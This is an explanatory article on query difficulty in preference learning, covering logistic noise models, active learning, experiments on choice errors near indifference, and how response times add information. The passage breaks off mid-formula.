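# Query difficulty in preference learning: the tradeoff between informative and easy questions

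## Learning preferences from noisy comparisons

Preference learning uses a person's choices to estimate what they want. The person usually compares two options and picks one, such as two bus services described in a survey, two ways a robot could reach across a table, or two answers from a chatbot. Each comparison is called a query, or a choice task in survey research. According to Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers of language models rely on comparisons partly because many people who could not write the ideal chatbot answer can still tell which of two is better. But each answer carries little information and takes someone's time, so it matters which queries the learner asks.

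*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan et al., 2019) uses the example of a household robot that clears plates from a table and has to learn how fast its user would like it to move. At the start, the robot treats every speed between 0 and 10 m/s as equally likely to be the user's ideal. If the user always chooses the option nearer to their ideal, a choice between two speeds shows which side of the midpoint between them the ideal is on, so the robot can search efficiently by halving the remaining range with every query. Seven answers would narrow the range to less than 0.1 m/s.

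The first query could halve the range by comparing 4.9 with 5.1 m/s, but nobody watching a robot arm can reliably tell those speeds apart. The answer will be little better than random. If the robot treats it as certain, it discards half the range, quite possibly the half that contains the right speed.

### Utility and the noise model

Reward-learning researchers and economists usually describe each option by a list of features, which are measurable properties such as speed, price or distance from an obstacle. The person's utility for an option, meaning how good it is by that person's own preferences, is a weighted sum of its features. The weights, written w, say how much each feature counts and in which direction. For two options A and B, let x be the features of A minus the features of B. The utility difference is then

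Δ = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

The person prefers A when Δ is positive and B when Δ is negative. A query with Δ close to zero is a near tie.

A weighted sum can represent a preference for a middling speed if the features include both the speed and its square. With invented weights of 12 on speed and −1 on speed squared, utility rises up to 6 m/s and falls beyond it. For 5.1 against 4.9 m/s, the feature differences are 0.2 and 2.0, so Δ = 12 × 0.2 − 2.0 = 0.4. For 8 against 2 m/s, they are 6 and 60, so Δ = 12. Both pairs have their midpoint at 5 m/s, so a correct answer to either one places the ideal speed on the same side of 5 m/s, but the utility difference is thirty times as large in the second pair.

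What remains is a rule that turns a utility difference into a probability of each answer. Such a rule is a noise model, and the most common one is the logistic formula:

P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ))

The number β is the scale parameter, which sets how sharply answers follow utility differences. At β = 0 the person answers at random, and as β grows without limit they always pick the better option. With β = 1 the formula gives these probabilities:

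| Utility difference Δ | Chance of choosing A | Chance of choosing B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 38% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% |
| 3 | 95% | 5% |

In every row but the first, choosing B is an error, meaning an answer that goes against the person's underlying preference. Each additional unit of Δ lowers the chance of choosing B by less. Going from Δ = 0 to Δ = 1 lowers it by 23 percentage points, while going from 2 to 3 lowers it by only 7. The person whose ideal is 6 m/s would wrongly choose 4.9 m/s over 5.1 m/s about 40 per cent of the time, and would almost never choose 2 m/s over 8 m/s.

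The idea behind the formula dates to *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), by the psychologist Louis Thurstone. An observer who compares the same two objects on different occasions does not always give the same verdict. Thurstone, whose examples were lifted weights and handwriting specimens, proposed that the impression an object makes fluctuates around a typical value, so the worse specimen sometimes looks better. In his model, the fluctuations follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution, which produces a curve very similar to the logistic one. In 1959 another psychologist, Duncan Luce, proposed that people choose each option with a probability proportional to a positive score. If the score is the exponential of β times the option's utility, the logistic formula follows exactly.

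The economist Daniel McFadden reached the same kind of model in 1974 but explained the randomness differently. The psychologists took choice itself to be random, whereas McFadden, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), treated each person's choice as deterministic and attributed the randomness to what the analyst does not know about the person and the options. A near tie is therefore hard for the person on Thurstone's account, but may be hard only for the analyst on McFadden's. Someone who picks 4.9 m/s may have a firm reason that the list of features leaves out, in which case the answer is not an error. A single answer is consistent with both accounts, but repeating the query helps to distinguish them, because a person with a firm reason should give the same answer twice. *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*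 (Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues, 2025) finds that people contradict themselves more often when they are close to indifference.

McFadden's version had an early success in forecasting. His team predicted that BART, the new railway in the San Francisco area, would carry 6.3 per cent of work trips, while the official forecast was about 15 per cent. The actual share in 1975 was 6.2 per cent. McFadden admits in Access Magazine that the forecast was partly right for the wrong reasons, because the model overestimated both how willing people were to walk to public transport and how many would keep taking the bus. Mistakes about individuals can cancel in a total, but they have less chance to do so when a robot is learning from one person.

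Economists and survey designers call this formula the logit model. Robotics researchers describe the human as "noisily rational" or Boltzmann-rational, and some, including Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, call β the rationality coefficient. Researchers who train language models call the formula the Bradley–Terry or Bradley–Terry–Luce model, and call utility "reward". Liu and colleagues show that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, fitting it to people's comparisons is logistic regression on the feature differences, which are the x defined above. Because these fields share the formula, mathematical results about it carry over from one to another, but findings about how people answer may not, since judging two chatbot answers is a different task from choosing a train.

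### Strong preferences or careful answers

The scale parameter and the weights enter the formula only as a product, because βΔ = β(w·x) = (βw)·x. For example, one user of the robot might have weights of 12 and −1 and a β of 1. Another might have weights of 24 and −2, so that every difference matters twice as much to them, but answer less carefully, with a β of 0.5. The formula gives both users the same probability for every answer to every query, so no number of comparisons can tell them apart. Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, attribute this to the fact that utility has no units, so the data cannot determine its scale.

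The ratios between weights are unaffected. Both users' ideal speed is 6 m/s, which is all a robot needs to know if it only has to pick a speed. The lost information matters when comparing people. Hess and Train describe decision-makers whose choices depend mostly on factors outside the model. Their estimated weights all come out small, which an analyst could easily mistake for a lack of interest in the features, when it only means that the model predicts these people's choices badly.

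Researchers usually get around the ambiguity by setting β to 1 and letting the estimated weights absorb its true value. Bierlaire describes this convention in *Note on the scale parameter* and warns that a parameter the data cannot identify still exists. Another convention scales the weight vector to length 1 and leaves β free. Either is harmless if β is constant, but fixing both β and the vector's length is a substantive assumption, because it commits the researcher to a particular error rate before anyone has answered a query. Ghosal and colleagues report that earlier work on learning rewards often left β out of the formula, which sets it to 1, or chose a fixed value by rule of thumb.

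Whether a query is a near tie in practice also depends on the product of β and the utility difference. With a utility difference of 0.4, 60 per cent of answers are correct at β = 1 and 98 per cent at β = 10. A learner with the wrong β will incorrectly predict which of its queries are hard.

### The active learning loop

A conventional survey settles its queries in advance. An active learner chooses each one in the light of the answers so far. Its current beliefs take the form of a probability distribution over the possible weights. It gives every candidate query a score, using a rule that researchers call the acquisition function, and puts the query with the best score to the person. When the answer comes back, the learner revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule,

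P(w | answer) ∝ P(answer | w) × P(w),

where the sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Weights that made the answer likely gain probability at the expense of weights that made it unlikely. Then the loop begins again with the revised beliefs. Planning the whole sequence of queries at the outset would in principle do better, but Bıyık and colleagues point out that this problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves it efficiently in general. Their learner looks one query ahead. In their simulations it picked each query from a pool of 500,000 that they had generated at random.

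The noise model supplies P(answer | w), so it determines how much one answer changes the robot's beliefs. Suppose the robot has narrowed the ideal speed to two equally likely candidates, 4 m/s and 6 m/s. (The weights for an ideal of 4 are 8 and −1.) The person says they prefer 5.1 to 4.9 m/s. With β = 1, someone whose ideal is 6 gives that answer 60 per cent of the time and someone whose ideal is 4 gives it 40 per cent of the time, so the robot's belief in 6 m/s rises from 50 to 60 per cent. If the robot had assumed error-free answers, it would have become certain of 6 m/s on this weak evidence. If the person instead says they prefer 8 to 2 m/s, the belief in 6 m/s rises above 99.99 per cent, which is justified because someone whose ideal is 4 would almost never give that answer.

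How should the learner score a query? One obvious idea is to ask whatever it is least able to predict, since there is no point in asking a question whose answer is already known. The standard measure of unpredictability is entropy, in units called bits. For an event with two outcomes, one of which has probability p, it is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, the most that two outcomes allow. A coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time has 0.47 bits, because guessing "heads" is usually right, and a coin with two heads has none. The measure extends to any number of outcomes. A hundred equally likely speeds have an entropy of 6.6 bits. Since the answer to a two-way query provides at most one bit, no strategy is guaranteed to find the right speed in fewer than seven queries. Halving the range is attractive because each query then provides a full bit,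 provided that the answers are correct. Entropy can describe the learner's beliefs about the weights as well as its prediction of the next answer. A query's information gain is the expected fall in the entropy of the learner's beliefs about the weights.

With candidates of 4 and 6 m/s, the robot considers both answers equally likely whether it asks about 4.9 against 5.1 or 2 against 8. Each answer therefore has an entropy of exactly one bit, so a rule based only on entropy would not favor 2 against 8, the query that would settle which candidate is right. The robot cannot predict the answer to that query because it does not know the person's weights, whereas most of the uncertainty about 4.9 against 5.1 comes from noise in the person's answers and would remain even if the robot knew the weights exactly.

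Early on, the robot can avoid the difficulty by spacing its options widely, but this gets harder as it learns. Once it has narrowed the ideal to between 5.9 and 6.1 m/s, a query that halves the remaining range has to be centred on 6. Even for the widest such pair, 2 and 10 m/s, Δ is at most 1.6 in either direction, so at β = 1 the person will answer wrongly at least one time in six. The person may therefore be least reliable on the queries whose answers the robot is least able to predict.

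## How often people err when options are nearly equal

The logistic formula predicts that errors become gradually more common as the utility difference shrinks. This is hard to check against real choices because nobody can observe a utility difference directly. Researchers usually estimate it by fitting a noise model to a person's choices, but that model already assumes that errors increase gradually.

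The first experiment to draw such a curve had a version of this problem. In *An Experimental Measurement of Utility*, Mosteller and Nogee (1951) offered people bets on poker dice and plotted how often each person accepted a bet against its estimated utility. The acceptance rate rose in an S-shaped curve. However, they had calculated each person's utilities from the bets that the person accepted about half the time, which they took to show indifference. The curve therefore had to pass through 50 per cent at a utility difference of zero, as they pointed out. They also chose which participants' curves to print. They meant the curves as illustrations, and the curves are weak evidence that acceptance rises gradually with utility.

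### A smooth curve from coin flips

In *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*, Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani cite their earlier experiments as evidence that people take longer and contradict their estimated preferences more often when two options have similar utilities. One of these, a betting experiment, came with a simulation showing that the usual method can be misleading.

The two economists simulated 93 people who flipped a coin to decide whether to accept each of 170 bets. They estimated each simulated person's attitude to risk with a standard random utility model, which adds random noise to each option's utility and assumes that people choose the option with the higher total. Then they plotted how often people accepted a bet against the estimated utility difference between betting and passing. The plot showed a regular S-shaped curve, much like the one that people with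 real preferences would produce.

The curve appears because fitting selects the attitude to risk that makes a person's choices look most sensible. Someone who decides by flipping a coin will, by chance, accept somewhat more of the long shots than of the safe bets, or the reverse. If they accept more of the long shots, the model classifies them as risk-seeking and assigns long shots a high utility. The plot then shows that they tend to accept bets with a high estimated utility, but this pattern only reflects the original chance imbalance.

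Researchers can fix this by estimating the person's utilities from half of the choices and drawing the curve from the other half, because luck in the first half does not carry over to the second. When Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani did this with the coin flips, the pattern disappeared.

### Bets on playing cards

The real participants were 93 university students, not counting three who had not understood the task. In each of 170 rounds they saw a red card numbered from 1 to 10, two black cards already drawn from a deck of ten, and a cash prize. For 10 cents they could bet that the next black card would beat the red one.

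Suppose the red card is an 8 and the black 2 and 4 are gone. Only two of the eight remaining black cards, the 9 and the 10, would win, so the chance of winning is 25 per cent and a prize of 40 cents would make the bet fair. If the prize is 24 cents, a cautious person should pass, but someone who enjoys risk could reasonably bet, so you can't tell from the cards alone which answer is an error. Across the rounds, prizes ranged from 50 per cent below the fair amount to 50 per cent above it, so accepting a bet never gained or lost more than 5 cents on average.

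Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani estimated each student's attitude to risk from the odd-numbered rounds and used it to calculate utility differences in the even-numbered rounds, then did the same in reverse. They counted a choice as an error if it went against the calculated utility difference. The average error rate was 27.3 per cent, and individual students' rates ranged from 10 to 44 per cent. The error rate was close to 50 per cent when the utility difference was near zero, and it fell gradually to near zero as the difference became very large. Coin flips analysed in the same way show no such pattern, which is good evidence that the gradual relation is real.

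The estimated utilities also explained the errors better than money did. Judged by expected value, the average amount of money a bet would bring, 36.3 per cent of choices were errors, and the acceptance rate rose unevenly as bets became more profitable. The experimenters also checked whether people made more errors when the numbers on the red and black cards were close, since people are slower and less accurate when they judge whether 6 is larger than 5 than when they compare 9 with 2. Once the experimenters accounted for the utility difference, a small gap between the numbers did not lead to more errors, although it slowed people down a little. If the difficulty of a query depends on the person's own utilities, an active learner cannot reliably tell which queries are hard until it has learned much of what it set out to learn.

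Response times followed the same pattern. The students took about two seconds on average, and they were slowest when the utility difference was near zero and faster when it was large in either direction. Response times showed no such relation to expected value. They provide a separate check because they were not used to estimate the utilities.

The figure of 27.3 per cent probably overstates how often the students acted against their own preferences, though. Each student's utilities depended on a single number for their attitude to risk, estimated from only 85 choices. When two options are nearly equal, a small mistake in that number can change which one appears better, so a choice that matched the student's preferences is counted as an error. Such mistakes also make the curve look more gradual than any student's actual behavior. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani got much the same results with several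 other assumptions about utility and noise, but those estimates would also have been imprecise.

A later paper by Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani shows how bad the imprecision can be. None of the standard methods they tried on two other collections of risky choices correctly predicted more than 60 per cent of new choices. It is implausible that people were making mistakes in all the rest, so some of the wrong predictions must be due to the models.

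### Choosing the longer line

Experimenters can avoid estimating utility by paying people for something measurable. Duffy and Smith (2023), in *Stochastic choice and imperfect judgments of line lengths*, showed 119 people pairs of lines on a screen and paid them according to the length of the line they chose. The longer line was therefore the better option for everyone, and choosing the shorter one was an error. Participants could see only one line at a time, but they could switch between them as often as they liked, with no time limit. Each participant made 120 choices.

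The gap between the lines ranged from 1 to 40 pixels, and a pixel was about half a millimetre wide. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three lengths of the longer line. Each figure comes from 238 answers.

| Gap in pixels | Longer line 160 pixels | Longer line 240 pixels | Longer line 320 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.5% | 50.8% | 49.2% |
| 3 | 66.4% | 63.9% | 55.0% |
| 5 | 76.1% | 69.3% | 69.3% |
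| 10 | 89.5% | 79.4% | 78.2% |
| 15 | 95.8% | 91.6% | 84.0% |
| 20 | 98.3% | 95.0% | 90.8% |
| 30 | 99.6% | 99.2% | 95.8% |
| 40 | 100% | 99.6% | 97.1% |

Accuracy rises steadily in all three columns, from about chance at a gap of 1 pixel to almost no errors at 40. Duffy and Smith also ran a test that doesn't depend on the shape of the curve. If line a is longer than b and b is longer than c, people should find comparing a with c at least as easy as comparing a with b or b with c. This held for 54 of the 56 sets of three lines they could test. Simulations of the experiment with logistic noise also typically gave 54, so chance can explain the two exceptions.

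The same gap is harder to see between longer lines. With a gap of 10 pixels, people were right 89.5 per cent of the time when the longer line measured 160 pixels and 78.2 per cent of the time when it measured 320. Accuracy seems to depend on the gap as a proportion of the length. A gap of 15 pixels in 160 is the same proportion as 30 in 320, and people were right 95.8 per cent of the time in both cases. A single value of β, applied to differences in payment, would wrongly predict higher accuracy in the second case, because that gap was worth twice as much money.

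Duffy and Smith also varied the stakes. An extra pixel was worth 10 cents in half of the trials and 5 cents in the other half, with one trial of each kind drawn at random for payment. People looked back and forth more often and took longer when the pay was higher, but they were no more accurate. Their estimated accuracy was a third of a percentage point lower at the higher rate, well within the margin of error. If utility is money and β is constant, a pair that people judged correctly 75 per cent of the time at the lower rate should have risen to 90 per cent at the higher one.

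The logistic formula treats caring more and perceiving more clearly as the same thing, but in this task caring more did not improve accuracy. The same may be true of the household robot's user, who could feel strongly about speed and still be unable to tell 4.9 from 5.1 m/s. Duffy and Smith cite several experiments on other tasks in which higher pay did improve accuracy, but people in those experiments were judging things they could count, such as dots, so extra effort could clearly help.

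Some of the errors were not random. People slightly favored the line on the left, and they also tended to favor the side they had chosen in the previous trial. Side preferences varied considerably between people, and models that included a separate side bias for each person fit the data far better. These habits have the most influence when the lines are hard to tell apart. A learner that asks about many near ties should therefore at least randomize which option appears on which side, or it may mistake these habits for preferences.

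#### The shape of the noise

Because the right answer is known, the line experiment can also help distinguish Thurstone's normal noise from the logistic formula. The logistic formula follows exactly if people's impressions of length vary according to the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell shape. Duffy and Smith fitted both kinds of noise to their data under 18 sets of assumptions, and Gumbel noise fitted better in 17 of them. When they checked this method on simulated experiments with each kind of noise, it identified the correct kind at least 92 per cent of the time.

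This is weaker evidence for the logistic formula than it looks. Its advantage is large in models that treat everyone as alike, but almost vanishes in those that let people differ in both their sensitivity to length and their bias toward one side. In one of those, the normal formula fits very slightly better. If people have normal noise but some are more careful than others, their pooled answers will include more errors on easy pairs than a single normal curve predicts, and the logistic formula will fit better for that reason alone. The simulations could not detect this problem because the simulated participants were all identical. The choice of formula makes little difference for near ties, where the two curves almost coincide. They differ mainly in the error rates they predict for easy queries.

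#### Slow mistakes

Wrong answers took about a second longer than right ones, after accounting for the gap, the length of the lines and differences between people. The delay was more than two seconds at the start of the session and had nearly disappeared by the end. Duffy and Smith warn that part of the delay may reflect differences in difficulty that their analysis missed, since people are slower and make more errors on hard pairs. This problem showed up clearly when they measured time in seconds but not when they used its logarithm.

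In an earlier experiment, described in Duffy and Smith (2020), *An economist and a psychologist form a line*, 112 people had up to 60 seconds to pick the longest of two to six lines. The second-longest line was 31 pixels shorter than the longest in easy trials, 11 pixels shorter in medium ones and one pixel shorter in difficult ones. In the published version, Duffy and Smith (2025) report that people found the longest line in 96, 75 and 38.5 per cent of these trials respectively, while their average times rose from 10 to 14 to 16 seconds. Guessing would have been right 29 per cent of the time, so people did only about 10 percentage points better than chance in the difficult trials, despite taking six seconds longer than in the easy ones.

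Slow errors fit a model in which people keep gathering information until more of it no longer seems worth the effort. But Duffy and Smith note that errors tend to be faster than correct answers when experimenters tell people to hurry. A slow answer is a sign of a close choice in these experiments, but an answer given in a hurry may be no more reliable than a slow one.

### Votes on language models

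Comparisons of language models, by contrast, usually combine answers from many people. If 60 per cent of votes favor model A, every voter might be close to indifferent and choose A 60 per cent of the time. Or 60 per cent of voters might always prefer A while the rest always prefer B, in which case nobody has made an error. Researchers can distinguish these cases only by repeating the query to the same people.

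For deciding which model wins more votes, the distinction does not matter, and Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, works out how many votes this takes. Call the distance between a model's win rate and 50 per cent its margin. With n votes, chance moves the observed win rate by about 0.5/√n in a typical sample. To have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm when there is none, the margin has to be about 3.24 times as large as that. Solving for n gives

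n ≈ 2.63 / margin².

A win rate of 70 per cent requires about 66 votes, 60 per cent requires 263, and 55 per cent requires more than a thousand, because halving the margin above 50 per cent quadruples the number of votes needed.

Lee applied the formula to Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, see answers from two models and vote for the better one. Of the 34 pairs of models with at least 200 votes for one side or the other, half had margins of 32 percentage points or more, which 26 votes are enough to detect. But six pairs had margins of 10 points or less. Their typical margin was 7.2 points, which requires about 506 votes, slightly more than Lee says such comparisons usually get. So a comparison may fail to find a winner only because it had too few votes.

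Near-equal pairs also made up 14 per cent of comparisons between image generators and 41 per cent of those between models that write code. These figures are less certain, because Lee included comparisons with as few as ten votes. With ten votes, a model whose true win rate is 70 per cent will appear within 10 points of even about a third of the time.

Arena users can also call a tie, and they do so more often when the models are closely matched. The median tie rate was 11.4 per cent across all well-sampled pairs and 21.1 per cent among those with margins of 10 points or less. The second figure is based on a handful of pairs, but across the whole set, tie rates also fell as margins grew.

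In Arena, ties become more common as the margin shrinks, which suggests that some voters see little difference between the answers. An even split could also arise without any difficult judgments, because almost every vote on a given pair of models concerns a different prompt. Model A could be clearly better at poetry and model B clearly better at arithmetic. Such differences alone, however, would give no obvious reason for ties to increase. It is unclear how many voters see little difference. Lee tries to separate variation between prompts from the randomness of individual votes, but with only one vote per prompt, the calculation attributes all of the variation to the prompts.

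### Lawyers' judgments of legal documents

Researchers can also study human judgments by deliberately creating outputs of different quality. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instructed a language model to respond to 30 legal tasks, such as analysing a court order or revising a contract clause, at three levels of quality, which they called excellent, good and intermediate. Fifty-one practicing lawyers then made 1,530 comparisons between documents of different levels.

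The lawyers chose the document from the higher level 66.9 per cent of the time. Adjacent levels were harder to separate than distant ones. In a subset of 300 comparisons that the lawyers later revisited, they had originally preferred excellent to good documents 64 per cent of the time and excellent to intermediate ones 74 per cent of the time. Combining all the answers on a task produced a ranking that put adjacent levels in the right order in 88 per cent of cases, and excellent above intermediate in 97 per cent. Individually unreliable answers can produce a reliable ranking if there are enough of them and they are right more often than wrong.

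Two lawyers comparing the same two levels on the same task agreed only 55.3 per cent of the time, which is about what the overall success rate implies. If each lawyer independently has a 66.9 per cent chance of choosing the higher level, two of them will agree 0.669² + 0.331² = 56 per cent of the time. The same calculation applies if two-thirds of lawyers firmly prefer the higher-level documents and one-third just as firmly prefer the others, so agreement between people cannot show whether individuals are inconsistent. Some of the disagreement may also come from the documents, since Yang and colleagues generated 50 versions at each level and two lawyers almost never saw the same pair.

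Choosing the lower level may not have been a mistake. The higher-level document was also the longer one in 99.3 per cent of comparisons. Yang and colleagues therefore replaced the lower-level document in some pairs with a new version that was longer than the excellent one, and asked some of the lawyers who had judged those pairs to judge them again. The share who preferred the excellent document fell from 70 to 44 per cent. The lawyers may have been using length as a shortcut, but a longer legal analysis can also cover more of what a client needs, so those who switched may have been following their own preferences both times.

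## Why close choices take longer, and what response times add

In the betting and line-length experiments, people were slower and less accurate when the options were close. The logistic formula predicts only what people choose, while the drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff proposed in 1978, also predicts how long they take. If close choices take longer, counting queries understates the time people spend on near ties. But a learner that records response times might also be able to estimate how strong a preference is, which a single choice does not show.

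### From drifting evidence to a choice

The model describes someone who gathers evidence about two options until they have enough to decide. In the version that Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, the person first spends a fixed time reading the query. The evidence then starts at zero, halfway between a barrier at +a and another at −a. It drifts towards the better option at an average rate of Δ, while random noise pushes it up and down. After t units of time, the evidence is

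E(t) = Δt + B(t),

where B(t) is Brownian motion, a continuous random walk with a mean of zero and a variance of t. The person chooses A when the evidence reaches +a and B when it reaches −a. They make an error if the noise carries the evidence to the wrong barrier.

A path that ends at +a is exp(2aΔ) times as likely when the drift is Δ as when it is −Δ, however long the path takes. By symmetry, this is also how many times more likely the person is to choose A than B, which gives

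P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2aΔ)).

This is the logistic formula with β = 2a. In this model, therefore, the scale parameter measures how cautious the person is.

The mean decision time follows from a similar argument. The noise averages out to zero, so the average evidence at the moment of decision is Δ times the mean decision time. Since the evidence always ends at +a or −a, its average is also a times the difference between the probabilities of choosing A and B. That difference is tanh(aΔ), where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. Hence

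mean decision time = (a/Δ) · tanh(aΔ),

which approaches a² as Δ approaches zero. With a = 1, the mean times for utility differences of 0, 1 and 2 are 1, 0.76 and 0.48. Even a perfect tie ends eventually, because the noise alone carries the evidence to a barrier.

Answering more cautiously reduces errors but takes disproportionately longer. At Δ = 0.5, raising a from 1 to 2 increases the share of correct answers from 73 to 88 per cent and makes the average decision 3.3 times as long.

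Individual response times vary widely around these averages. Formulas in *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) imply a standard deviation of 0.82 at a tie, where the mean is 1, and 0.32 at Δ = 2, where the mean is 0.48. A single slow answer is therefore weak evidence of a close choice, even if the model is exactly right.

The model is too simple to explain why wrong answers were slower than right ones in the line experiment, since it predicts that right and wrong answers to a query take equally long. Barriers that move closer together over time would explain the difference, because people would then make their slowest decisions on the least evidence.

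### What a near tie costs in time

A fair test of whether close queries are worth a person's limited time compares pairs whose feature differences are the same size. For example, a bus that is ten minutes faster than its rival but costs a pound more may be about equally good, while one that is ten minutes faster and a pound cheaper is clearly better. For such pairs, the statistical information that a choice provides about the weights is proportional to P(choose A) × P(choose B), which is highest at a tie. The table shows the result for a = 1, with both measures of information expressed relative to a tie.

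| Utility difference Δ | Better option chosen | Mean decision time | Information per answer | Information per unit of decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (tie) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

The near tie keeps its advantage when time is taken into account, but the advantage is smaller. This holds for any value of a, because the last column equals 2aΔ/sinh(2aΔ), which is below 1 whenever Δ is not zero. Including reading time increases the near tie's advantage, because easy queries have to be read too. If reading takes as long as the average decision at a tie, the last column becomes 1, 0.48 and 0.10.

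These figures assume the learner can tell which queries are close. Li and colleagues simulated a learner that looks for a person's favorite option by repeatedly discarding those that seem worst. They first gave it the true weights and did not penalize slow answers. Favoring close queries helped when the utility differences were moderate. In a more realistic test, the learner had to estimate the weights, and each answer used up part of a time budget. Favoring close queries then gave worse results than ignoring closeness. Either change could explain the worse results, but the calculation above suggests that poor estimates of the weights did more harm than slow answers.

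### Whether people deliberate too long

It seems odd to spend the most time on the decisions that matter least. If two options are almost equal, choosing the worse one makes little difference. People may need time to discover that the options are close, though someone who has deliberated for a long time without deciding has good reason to suspect a near tie and could simply pick one.

When Hausfeld and Resnjanskij (2018) made time more valuable, people decided faster and made more errors, as one would expect if they were weighing accuracy against other uses of their time. But Hausfeld and Resnjanskij acknowledge that other experiments appear to conflict with their account, because people in those experiments took longer to choose between lotteries of similar utility.

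*Irrational Time Allocation in Decision-Making* (Oud, Krajbich and colleagues, 2016) provides more direct evidence that people deliberate too long. Participants would have done better by giving more time to problems where the best option was worth much more than the alternative, but they spent too long on problems where the difference was small. The experimenters improved how participants allocated their time by cutting them off when they took too long, which should not have helped if participants were already using their time as well as they could.

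A time limit might not help a preference learner in the same way, though. The person loses little by choosing the worse of two similar options, but the learner uses that choice to estimate weights that will affect other decisions. In the diffusion model, lowering the barriers to answer faster also lowers β, so each answer to a near tie provides less information.

### Preferences without an assumed noise distribution

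Most learners infer a preference from whichever option a person chooses more often. This can go wrong if the noise is lopsided. Suppose someone feels A is better by 1 on 60 per cent of occasions, and B is better by 3 on the other 40 per cent. They choose A more often, but on average they feel B is better by 0.6.

In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) show how response times can rule out such cases. They allow noise of almost any shape, provided it averages to zero, and assume that people answer faster when they feel a larger difference between the options at that moment. In the example, the choices of B come from strong feelings, so they should be fast. If they are slow instead, the noise cannot be lopsided in this way.

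Let p be the probability of choosing A. Let F_A(t) be the share of A choices that take no longer than t, and F_B(t) the same for B. The data reveal that A is at least as good as B if

F_B(t) ≤ [p / (1 − p)] · F_A(t) for every time t.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − p makes the condition easier to check. Suppose someone has answered the same query 100 times. The condition holds if, for every cutoff time, the answers given within that time include at least as many A answers as B answers. If the person chose A 60 times and B 40 times, but gave only 10 of the A answers and 15 of the B answers within one second, the condition fails and the data don't settle which option the person prefers.

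When p is just above one half, the condition requires choices of B to be slower than choices of A. It becomes easier to meet as p rises. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer prove that it always holds if the data come from a model with symmetric noise, such as the logistic formula, or from a drift-diffusion model with constant or narrowing barriers. A researcher who assumes one of these models therefore loses nothing by using the condition if the model is correct, and may avoid a false conclusion if it is wrong.

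If the noise is symmetric, response times can also rank two options that the person has never compared. Suppose someone usually chooses an apple over a biscuit and a pear over the same biscuit. Choosing the apple quickly and the pear slowly would suggest that they prefer the apple. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani use a version of the method that compares one response time for each fruit. They take the fastest choices of the fruit that make up half of all answers comparing it with the biscuit, and use the slowest time among them. If someone chose the apple in eight out of ten trials, this is the fifth fastest of those eight. With symmetric noise, the difference that a person feels is above the true difference half of the time, so this is how long an answer should take when they feel exactly the true difference. The fruit with the shorter time is the one they prefer.

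In tests on human data, this method correctly predicted 76 and 72 per cent of new choices on the two collections of risky choices where the standard methods predicted at most 60 per cent. In an earlier test on snacks, it predicted 81 per cent. Its advantage disappeared when Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani assumed that the noise has the same distribution for every pair, so that the method could predict how often people will choose each option. The method also needs people to answer each query several times, which is usually undesirable in active learning.

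### Estimating the strength of a preference

Methods that assume a diffusion model can make do with fewer repeats. Score a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1. The argument that gave the mean decision time also shows that

Δ / a = mean choice / mean decision time.

Li and colleagues calculate this ratio for each query and fit it to the feature differences x with ordinary linear regression to estimate w/a. The unknown a does not affect which option ranks highest.

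Response times help most on easy queries. Suppose a = 1 and the learner wants to distinguish a utility difference of 2 from one of 3. If the person answers the query 50 times, the probability that they choose the better option every time is 40 per cent for a difference of 2 and 88 per cent for a difference of 3. Fifty identical choices are therefore quite likely in either case. But the mean decision times are 0.48 and 0.33, and 50 answers give a precise enough estimate of the mean to tell the two cases apart. Li and colleagues give the example of an online shop whose customers skip nearly every product it recommends. The choices are almost all the same, but a quick skip suggests a stronger dislike than a slow one.

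If a is known, a choice and its decision time together provide information about Δ equal to the mean decision time. For utility differences of 0, 1 and 2, this information is 1, 0.76 and 0.48, compared with 1, 0.42 and 0.07 for the choice alone. Response time adds nothing at an exact tie, but it increases the information almost sevenfold at Δ = 2. Each unit of decision time therefore provides the same information whatever the utility difference. Near ties are still somewhat better when reading time is counted, because they provide more information for each query the person has to read.

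Response times could also help to separate strong preferences from careful answers, which choices alone cannot do. The two robot users' choices look identical, but in the diffusion model the one with twice the weights and half the β would decide four times as fast on every query. This works only if the evidence is equally noisy for both users, because doubling a user's drift, barriers and noise together would change neither their choices nor their speed.

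To test the estimator, Li and colleagues fitted the diffusion model to each participant in three datasets of human choices and simulated new answers from the fitted models. Learners that used both choices and response times found the best option more reliably than those that used only choices. They did about as well when they treated the whole response time as decision time, including the time spent reading. But the simulated people followed the diffusion model exactly, so the test does not show how well the estimator would work on real response times.

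#### One answer per pair

People who compare chatbot answers or generated images usually see each pair only once, so there is no average time to divide by. The learner has to predict the mean time for each pair from its features, and a poor prediction distorts the estimated utility. Sawarni and colleagues designed a loss function, the measure of error that a model minimizes in training, to limit the damage. With a = 1, it is the average over all answers of

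[Y − (T − t)Δ₀ − tΔ]²,

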